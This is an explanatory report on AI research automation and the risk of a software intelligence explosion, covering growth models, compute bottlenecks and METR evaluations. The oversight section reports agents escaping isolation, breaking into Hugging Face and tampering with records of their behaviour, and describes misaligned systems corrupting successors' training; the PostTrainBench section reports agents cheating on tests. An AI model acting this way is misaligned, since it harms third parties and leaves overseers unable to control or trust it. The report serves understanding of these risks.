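# AI R&D automation and the risk of a software intelligence explosion

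## The feedback loop in AI research and the dangers expected from it

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This is part of what researchers call AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do AI development work that human researchers and engineers used to do. Automation is partial while people still do some of that work, such as deciding which problems to pursue, and full once AI systems do all of it. No company has reported full automation.

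AI research differs from other work that AI systems have taken on because it can produce a better researcher. If each new system speeds up the research behind the next one, progress could accelerate sharply even without new chips. A software intelligence explosion is an acceleration of this kind that compresses years of progress into months or less. "Software" covers everything that improves AI apart from the hardware: algorithms, training data, code and working methods. The hardware side is compute, the chips and processing time that companies use to train and run AI models and to test research ideas.

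The feedback loop is called recursive self-improvement, but writers define it differently. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) includes every case where AI helps build better AI, whether people do nearly all of the work or none of it, and even if the gains soon taper off. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Ord's definition suits a gradual change better, and under it recursive self-improvement has already begun.

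### How the loop works

In the AI research feedback loop, a company with a fixed stock of chips trains a new AI system and sets many copies of it to work on the company's own research, often before releasing it to customers. The copies write training code, run experiments, generate training data and look for faults. Some of this work yields improvements, such as an algorithm that reaches the same level of ability with half the compute. The company uses these improvements to build its next system, which is more capable or needs less compute to run. The same chips can then run better AI researchers or more of them, and the company immediately puts them to work on the system after that.

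*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large an automated research staff could be. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, which have a stake in the answer. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced around 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly one researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's compute could supply the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a factor of ten either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ today.

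That estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need about as much compute to run as current ones, and that all the compute OpenAI now uses to serve customers would go to automated researchers. It also counts researchers rather than measuring their output. Millions of automated researchers would duplicate one another's work, and some problems can't be solved until earlier ones have been. Adding researchers therefore does not guarantee more results. Progress accelerates only if better software adds research capacity faster than new ideas get harder to find, and only if there is enough compute for experiments.

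Technologies have fed back into their own development before. Better computer chips run better chip-design software, for example, but people still did most of the designing. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ because each advance would speed up a larger share of the work than the last, as AI systems replace people on more tasks. They also suggest that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if AI companies had a tenth of their present researchers, which gives some reason to expect that a much larger staff would speed it up.

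Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects to the step where the work "yields an improvement", because someone or something has to judge whether a change is an improvement. A loop without people needs an automatic signal to replace human judgement, and good signals exist mainly where a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics. Systems trained on such signals get better at checkable tasks, but not necessarily at choosing research directions. He compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. The objection has force, but AI research is fairly well suited to automation. It is mostly digital, many of its results are measurable (how fast the training code runs, how much compute it takes to reach a given score), and AI companies hold unmatched data on how their own staff do research.

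### Three loops and their speeds

In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe three separate feedback loops through which better AI can improve AI. In the software loop, AI systems develop better training algorithms, better synthetic data and better ways to use compute while a model runs. In the chip technology loop, they do the design work of semiconductor companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots build the factories and make more chips.

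The software feedback loop is the fastest because nothing has to be manufactured. A company can copy an improved system onto the chips it already owns and use it in research almost at once. A better chip design can't be used until a factory makes the chip, and a new factory takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review led by Bengio. Using robots to build chip factories would first require factories to make the robots. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, which slows the software loop, but in the meantime a company can keep improving a model it has already trained.

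Davidson and colleagues put the chance that a feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The software loop has the lowest estimate, though it could start soonest. They are confident about chip production because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in robot design adds to that growth. Since the effects of the loops add up, they give about 75% for software and chip technology together and 90% for all three. These figures are guesses from what they call a rough research note, and they leave out regulation and anything else people might do to slow progress.

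### The argument before the systems existed

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, the machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether each improvement would make the next one easier or harder, a question Good had not raised. He framed it in terms of the returns to cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further a mind improves when it spends its gains on improving itself. He thought the returns were high, partly because human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet human abilities exceed those of chimpanzees by far more than that. The economist Robin Hanson had already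 disputed this picture in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He argued that innovation consists of many small advances by many contributors who trade with and copy one another, so a single project would struggle to outgrow everybody else. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that change would be fast but continuous. He expected someone to build a system that is good at improving AI before anyone builds one that is superb at it, and the world economy to double in four years before it first doubles in one.

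Other researchers studied how a system could trust its successor. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is useful. The Löbian obstacle, named after Löb's theorem in logic, is that a consistent system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Such a system therefore cannot trust a successor with equally strong reasoning merely because the successor also acts only on proofs.

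### AI development as a dangerous capability

AI companies test their models, and by 2023 researchers were proposing to test for skill at AI development itself. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) lists it among nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception and weapons acquisition. The paper defines extreme risks as those of harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable political disruption. A model has the AI development capability if it could build new AI systems from scratch, including dangerous ones, or adapt existing models to perform better on risky tasks. A model also qualifies if, as an assistant, it makes people significantly more productive at building AI with both civilian and harmful uses.

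Today's coding systems arguably fit that last part already. This matters less than it may seem, because Shevlane and colleagues were mainly worried about combinations of capabilities, and they wanted the tests to inform decisions about whether to delay or pause a training run or hold back a release. Much of the danger in a software intelligence explosion comes from what they called structural risks, which depend on how a system interacts with political and economic forces. They left these risks out because testing a model reveals little about them.

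The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, treats acceleration as one of several plausible futures. Its scenarios for 2030 range from stagnation to AI systems that match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and work on broad goals by themselves. In the fastest scenario, growing contributions from AI coding assistants amplify the gains from larger training runs and algorithmic breakthroughs. The report finds minimal empirical understanding of what happens when AI automates its own research, and names two large unknowns: how much human oversight the process will need, and whether slow, large-scale experiments will hold it back. Companies have published a good deal about their own automation since February, so the finding about empirical understanding is now somewhat out of date.

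### Three dangers, and the replies to them

Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to bring benefits such as medical cures forward by years or decades. They also describe three ways it would raise the risks of advanced AI.

First, capabilities could grow faster than society can respond. In a mostly digital field such as cybersecurity, attack and defence might both move at the speed of AI systems. Defence is harder in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread on their own, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer vaccines. Models with dangerous biological skills might also arrive before good safeguards against misuse. Ord adds that faster progress means bigger jumps in ability between releases, so society loses the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

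Chan and colleagues accept that AI can speed up defensive work too, and that the physical world will slow the threats down. New technologies need experiments, specialised materials and supply chains, and they have to comply with regulation. These points are most reassuring about threats that need factories, such as new weapons in large numbers. With an engineered virus, the same delays mainly slow the defenders.

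The second danger is loss of human oversight. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice that something is wrong with a new system, and in time they lose the expertise to recognise it. AI systems cannot yet reliably oversee other AI systems. A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could then tamper with the training of its successors. In Ord's version, a single such system might deliberately corrupt every later one. Anthropic describes a less dramatic path, in which the rare faults of present models compound from one generation to the next while people understand them less and less.

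Chan and colleagues cite an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 as evidence that systems can already escape their containment. The company had given about 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained internet access without authorisation, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to obtain private information and tried to tamper with the records of their own behaviour. They were not building a successor, so the incident provides evidence about escape but little about corrupted training. Automated researchers could also do safety research, perhaps enough to keep pace, which is the usual reply to these concerns. But people would have to check that work, since it would come from the same systems whose trustworthiness is in doubt.

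The third danger is that checks on power could erode. States, companies and branches of government restrain one another only while none of them can vastly out-think and outmanoeuvre the rest. An intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a decisive one. Suppose one developer is four months ahead of its nearest rival when its progress becomes ten times faster. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the developer will have made more than three years of progress at the old pace. The developer might also be the only one with access to the new systems for a while, if it uses them internally before releasing anything. A state could similarly turn a modest military lead into a dominant one, and rivals who expect this have a reason to threaten or attack early.

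AI could also concentrate power more slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that even a dictator depends on officials and soldiers who can refuse to cooperate. A government that could give their jobs to loyal AI systems would no longer need their cooperation. A company or country with a temporary lead might also make that lead permanent by securing scarce minerals or sites for power generation before others see their value.

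The counterargument, which resembles Hanson's, is that technology spreads as competitors copy it, so no one keeps a lead for long. Chan and colleagues grant that diffusion could help preserve checks on power, and that progress in fields where defence has the advantage might make the world more stable. The disagreement is about whether rivals can copy advances faster than the leader makes new ones. A developer that keeps its best systems in-house makes copying harder.

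MacAskill and Moorhouse are more concerned about dangers arriving together than about any single one. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade. New weapons, AI-assisted coups, the legal standing of digital minds and claims to resources in space would require decisions within a few years. Many of those decisions would be hard to reverse, and human judgement would not speed up to match. They calculate that at ten times the pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would have led to a far riskier course.

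Some commentators doubt that anything so abrupt is coming. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he saw no real cause for concern and expected AI to keep progressing, perhaps faster and perhaps not. Change may also be more gradual because AI systems may become superhuman in narrow fields, such as mathematics, well before they do so in general. Anthropic takes full recursive self-improvement seriously, but it also expects bottlenecks to limit how quickly most people's lives change, because no amount of intelligence can reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward. But slow institutions also delay the response to a danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the American regulator met to discuss the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the rules require at least 15 days'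 public notice. They also argue that people can't leave every such problem for a well-behaved superintelligence to solve, because some decisions will have to be made before one exists.

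## What growth models say about acceleration and bottlenecks

In Charles Jones's 1995 economic growth model, ideas get harder to find, so technology advances at a steady rate only if research effort keeps growing. Most mathematical work on a software intelligence explosion applies some version of this model to AI.

### The condition for acceleration

In the version that Chan and colleagues use, A stands for software quality and E for research labour. Software quality doubles when, for example, a company can run equally able AI systems on half the compute. Leaving out a constant, the speed of improvement is

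dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, the speedup is smaller because they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a constant number of researchers would improve software by the same percentage every year. If β is positive, that percentage shrinks as software gets better.

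Today E grows when companies hire. Under full automation it grows with the software, because systems that need half the compute can run in twice the number on the same chips. E is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, c · A^(λ−β). This rate rises as software improves only if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that r, the ratio λ/β, exceeds 1. At exactly 1 the doublings come at regular intervals, and below 1 each takes longer than the one before. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1+λ−β instead, which passes 1 at the same point.)

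Chan and colleagues give an example where λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how fast software alone doubles training efficiency. Each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or roughly 17 months, progress is more than ten times faster than at the start. The first row below shows their example, and the other two rows show illustrative cases with different exponents but the same first doubling time.

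| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for nine doublings | Pace afterwards, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | 11 times |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.39 | 87% | 25 months | 3.4 times |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 123% | 107 months | 0.15 times |

With r at 0.7, the loop still improves software about 500-fold, but this takes nearly nine years, including two years for the ninth doubling. The middle row has the same r as the first but accelerates much more gently, taking about 32 months to reach a tenfold pace. So r determines whether progress accelerates, and the gap between λ and β determines how sharply.

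### Estimates of r and their weaknesses

The exponents in the worked example come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared the growth of research effort with the growth of software efficiency in three subfields of AI. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last, for language models, is entirely above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites them alongside an older estimate of 0.83 for computer chess.

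The inputs are poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers in a field, which leaves out ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields. They also measured training efficiency, but the number of automated researchers a company can run depends on how much compute a finished model uses. A λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means researchers get more productive as more of them work in parallel.

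Growth in compute is a bigger problem for these estimates. Companies were also buying far more chips over the period they cover, and some algorithms help only in large training runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains at high compute and fairly small ones at low compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that algorithms for the main phase of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some of that progress would have been impossible with a fixed stock of chips, so the historical figures probably overstate r for an explosion driven by software alone.

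Correcting other omissions would raise the estimate. Most of the figures exclude improvements made after the main phase of training, such as fine-tuning and better tools. The model also equates a cleverer researcher with some number of ordinary ones. If no number of ordinary researchers can replace a much cleverer one, gains in ability matter more than the model implies.

Counting compute as a separate research input changes the result from acceleration to slowdown. Suppose that labour and compute each contribute to research in proportion to what companies spend on them. In a software-only explosion only labour grows, so r is multiplied by labour's share of that spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model. This reduces r from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, which is below 1, so progress slows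 down. Applying the same method to the growth in OpenAI's staff and compute since late 2022 also gives a figure below 1.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson nevertheless concluded from the historical record that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Their paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. They compared how fast software improved in several fields with how fast research inputs grew, and put r between 1 and 4. Their argument begins once AI systems have automated all of the research, so it depends heavily on whether compute would hold those systems back.

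### How large an explosion could be

An r above 1 does not determine how fast progress would be at the start or how long the acceleration would last. Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model simulated the approach to full automation, including hardware research and growing investment. Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) models the software loop after full automation in more detail.

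Their simulation begins when a company replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute stays constant. They run the simulation many times, drawing three uncertain quantities at random. The first is the immediate speed-up of software progress, between 2 and 32 times with a median of 8. The second is r, reduced to allow for the fixed compute, between 0.4 and 3.6 with a median of 1.2. The third is the room left for improvement before software hits fundamental limits, between 6 and 16 factors of ten. As software nears those limits, r falls towards zero.

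In about 60% of the runs, more than three years of AI progress happen in less than one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years do. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of recent AI progress, so three years of overall progress in one year requires six years of software progress. The median initial speed-up of 8 times would be enough for that if it lasted. The 60% figure therefore depends heavily on the initial speed-up, and r matters mainly for whether the pace drops too soon. Evidence on the size of the initial speed-up is thin. Five researchers estimated the overall speed-up, and their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers, though they think a thirtyfold speed-up over a year would require a major change in how AI works.

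### The dispute over compute

The argument over compute bottlenecks is about how far extra research labour can replace compute for experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, a company short of chips can always compensate with enough research labour, for instance by designing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, adding researchers can speed up progress only to a limit. If it is exactly 1, there is no limit, but extra labour achieves less than it would if compute grew too.

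Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, argued that the elasticity is probably below 1, as it commonly is elsewhere in the economy. It pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch thought that with such a figure, a software explosion would end before making AI ten times more efficient. Under the standard formula, with labour and compute weighted equally, software progress can reach at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times its starting pace, where σ is the elasticity. For an elasticity of 0.7, the limit is about five times today's pace, even with unlimited superintelligent researchers.

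Davidson thinks this is too low to be believable. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he argues that the manufacturing estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Economists find higher elasticities over longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whatever has become abundant, and fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks. He guesses that the elasticity is between about 0.83 and 1, which puts the ceiling at 32 times the present pace or higher. Compute would then become a bottleneck late in an explosion rather than at the start.

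Davidson's most important reply is that the supply of experiments isn't fixed, because when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of AI ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs are informative, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of those. Davidson points out that this number fell over the past decade, since training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is some evidence against the objection, but the number of researchers and the total amount of compute also rose, which could have masked a shortage. He put the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%, defining an explosion as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute (chips and software efficiency combined) within a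 year on existing hardware.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers at AI companies. They used data on staff, wages, compute and chip prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations in total. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over those years, and the companies bought a great deal more of it per researcher, which suggests that the two inputs are easy to substitute. The estimated elasticity is 2.58.

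Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis on the assumption that useful experiments must grow along with frontier training runs. In this version, the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford. The cost of each experiment rose faster than wages because training runs were growing so quickly. Companies still devoted a larger share of spending to compute, as they would if researchers could not replace the experiments. The estimated elasticity of substitution is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

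Under the first result, an explosion needs only r above 1. Under the second, it needs ideas to get easier to find as software improves, and in that case human researchers alone could have set one off. We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every company. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in the version where that number matters most. The first result is also sensitive to how chip prices are calculated. When they used a different method, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold between the two results. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments. We still need evidence on how far this works as frontier scales grow, and companies are best placed to provide it.

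### Tasks that AI systems cannot do

The models discussed so far assume that AI does all of the research. Tadepalli drops this assumption and splits progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI systems can do, and efficiency, the amount of research they produce per unit of compute on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves quickly, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks, and the automated workforce doesn't grow.

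The size of the human bottleneck depends on how well progress on one task makes up for a lack of progress on another (the elasticity of substitution). With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, AI systems that could do half of all research tasks would raise research capacity only about sixfold, even if they were infinitely efficient. If they could do 90% of tasks, the limit would be over 350-fold.

To estimate how fast capability grows, he uses the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled about every four months since 2023. Combining this with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work people still do. An explosion requires returns above 1. His calculation gives a return of 3.45 for capability, while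 the return for efficiency is 1.07, barely above the threshold. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations, but he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Uncertainty about the pace of efficiency gains matters more than uncertainty about all his other inputs combined.

This supports the case for an explosion only if long tasks are hard to automate because of their length. A short task, such as deciding which problem to pursue, may be hard to automate for other reasons. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so it can't be used to answer Whitfill and Wu's question of whether compute bottlenecks would prevent an explosion.

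Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two stages that use equal amounts of compute, where AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that stage's compute to zero would halve the total, and then progress would stop. They expect growth spurts of this kind, particularly where a computer can check the results using few resources. AI's ability to optimise algorithms could also accelerate without much acceleration in its other abilities.

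Feedback from outside software might keep the process going. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) model software, hardware and the wider economy as a network in which each part speeds up others. They put the strengths of the links in a matrix, and growth accelerates when its dominant eigenvalue, a measure of the combined feedback, exceeds 1. Feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration can therefore sustain it together. In their model, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks are not automated. Feedback through hardware takes years, though, so this is a weaker argument for an explosion on existing chips.

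### Time and measurement

In Chan and colleagues' example, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, so any number of doublings would fit within about 19 months. Taken literally, this means software would improve without limit in that time. Nobody expects this, but Ord shows that even approaching such a vertical asymptote is harder than the equation implies, because the equation treats improvement as continuous, while a real loop moves in steps from one AI system to its successor.

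Growth can reach a vertical asymptote only if the time per generation shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. If each generation takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many can happen by any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so there can be no asymptote however large the improvements become. In the worked example, the ninth doubling of software quality takes about two weeks, but a large training run can take three months. To keep up that pace, companies would have to make each new model many times better than the last or find most of their gains without retraining.

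Ord expects progress to speed up as AI shortens the generation time, then settle into a faster exponential once that time can't fall further, and then level off. This path could still be dangerous, because even a steady tenfold speed-up, which has no asymptote, delivers a decade of progress each year.

The philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that ideas get harder to find, that bottlenecks will slow any process with many parts, and that enormous growth in computing power has produced only modest, steady gains in ability, as in chess ratings. The growth models already include the first two effects, and the dispute is over their size. Ord's work suggests a reply to the third objection. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player whose rating rises linearly has exponentially improving odds against a fixed opponent. Whether progress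 looks linear or explosive can therefore depend on the scale, which also means that a rising curve on some index of AI ability is weak evidence for an explosion.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partly automated research already meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and multiply three quantities: how much software improves with research effort, how much ability improves with software, and how much research effort rises with ability. The first is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is about 6.5. Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1, which requires each additional point on the index to raise research effort by at least 15%.

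They have almost no direct evidence on the third quantity, so they estimate it from staff surveys. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had little measurable effect on engineers' speed. More recently, Anthropic staff reported working four times faster with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The loop therefore falls short of sustaining itself, probably by more than this comparison suggests, because people tend to overestimate their own speed-up and labour is only one input to research.

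The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9% figure. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. Using that estimate in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below 9% and so reverses the conclusion. But a twofold speed-up, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, is only about 4% per point, below both thresholds.

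They have better evidence that the loop is getting stronger than of how strong it is now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and the authors think the gain per point is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

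## What tests of AI systems on research work show

The growth models depend on how much AI research can be automated, and most estimates of this come from tests of AI systems. Tadepalli, for instance, used METR's time horizons to estimate how fast AI is taking over research tasks. Time horizons are good evidence about well-defined software tasks whose results a computer can check. AI research also includes a lot of other work, which fewer tests cover and on which AI systems do worse.

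### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first pays skilled people to do a set of software tasks and records how long the successful ones take. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. For each system, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from a task's length in human time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. The curve can be written as

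P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the time horizon. Take a system with a horizon of 10 hours and a k of 0.86, which puts its 80% horizon at about a fifth of its 50% horizon, as in METR's early results. It would complete 80% of two-hour tasks and 23% of 40-hour ones. The horizon is not a measure of how long the system itself works, which is usually much less.

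METR's first study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., March 2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. The long-run trend stayed the same, but the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
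|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because the suite had too few tasks that the model couldn't do. In March 2026, METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours for the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

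METR added much longer tasks, and more open-ended ones, for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon (the length of task AI can finish, measured by how long it takes a person) is doubling every 3.6 months. That is faster than people close to the work expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, recalls guessing in January that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Another early-2026 essay, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 because companies could not keep multiplying the compute they spend on reinforcement learning (training by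 trial and reward). The November figure shows no slowdown yet, but it is only loosely comparable with earlier figures because the tasks changed.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. People had done only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January suite, and METR estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if more skilled people did the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

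Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates the relationship between length and difficulty from the data, and finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for AI systems. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Much of the increase from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in that easier range, so the horizon probably overstates progress in those two years. The growth since then was on longer tasks, so this effect doesn't account for it.

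### Work that a computer can't mark

A suite of this kind favours tasks with a clear goal and an automatic check. Even in programming, work can pass the check without being good enough to use. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing code that recent AI agents wrote for a popular benchmark.

METR has started to test models' judgement directly. In one task, models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers score the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that none of the designs was useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below" a year ago. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but they suggest fast improvement from a low base.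 Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Evaluations of single models show the same split. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. On a more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and gave weight to the wrong information. METR thought the model probably could not reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, was substantially better at checkable tasks, but METR (2026) still thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI R&D. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of the Mythos 5.2 findings before METR approved it.

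Some of the evidence on judgement is favourable. In work cited by Chan and colleagues, AI systems predicted more accurately than human experts which research ideas would succeed and which next steps were worth taking. These results held only in some situations, and picking the better of several given options is easier than thinking of a good one. Still, the results count against the idea that systems trained mainly on checkable work cannot acquire good judgement.

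### Tests built from AI research

In 2024 Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR published *RE-Bench*, which gave AI agents and 61 human experts the same seven machine learning problems, such as making training code run faster. With two hours for each attempt, the best agents scored four times as high as the humans. With eight hours the humans were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the humans scored twice as high as the best agents. The agents tried things quickly but gained less from extra time. Today's agents work productively for far longer, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

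*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) covers a whole stage of AI development, in which a company turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. An agent gets a small raw model, one chip and ten hours to raise the model's score on a given test by any method. The best agent in the original paper averaged 23%, compared with 51% for the versions released by the models' own developers. Agents could do better than the developers on a narrow goal. One trained a small Google model to 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by handing in a model that somebody else had already trained. A research loop without people would need automated checks for cheating, since an agent that cheats passes on a worse model with a higher score.

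METR uses a similar task in its evaluations before release. Its September tests of Claude Opus 5.5 included a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible (METR, 2026). Success on this task is easy to measure, and Mythos 5.2's strong result on it was a main reason METR thought that model had improved so much.

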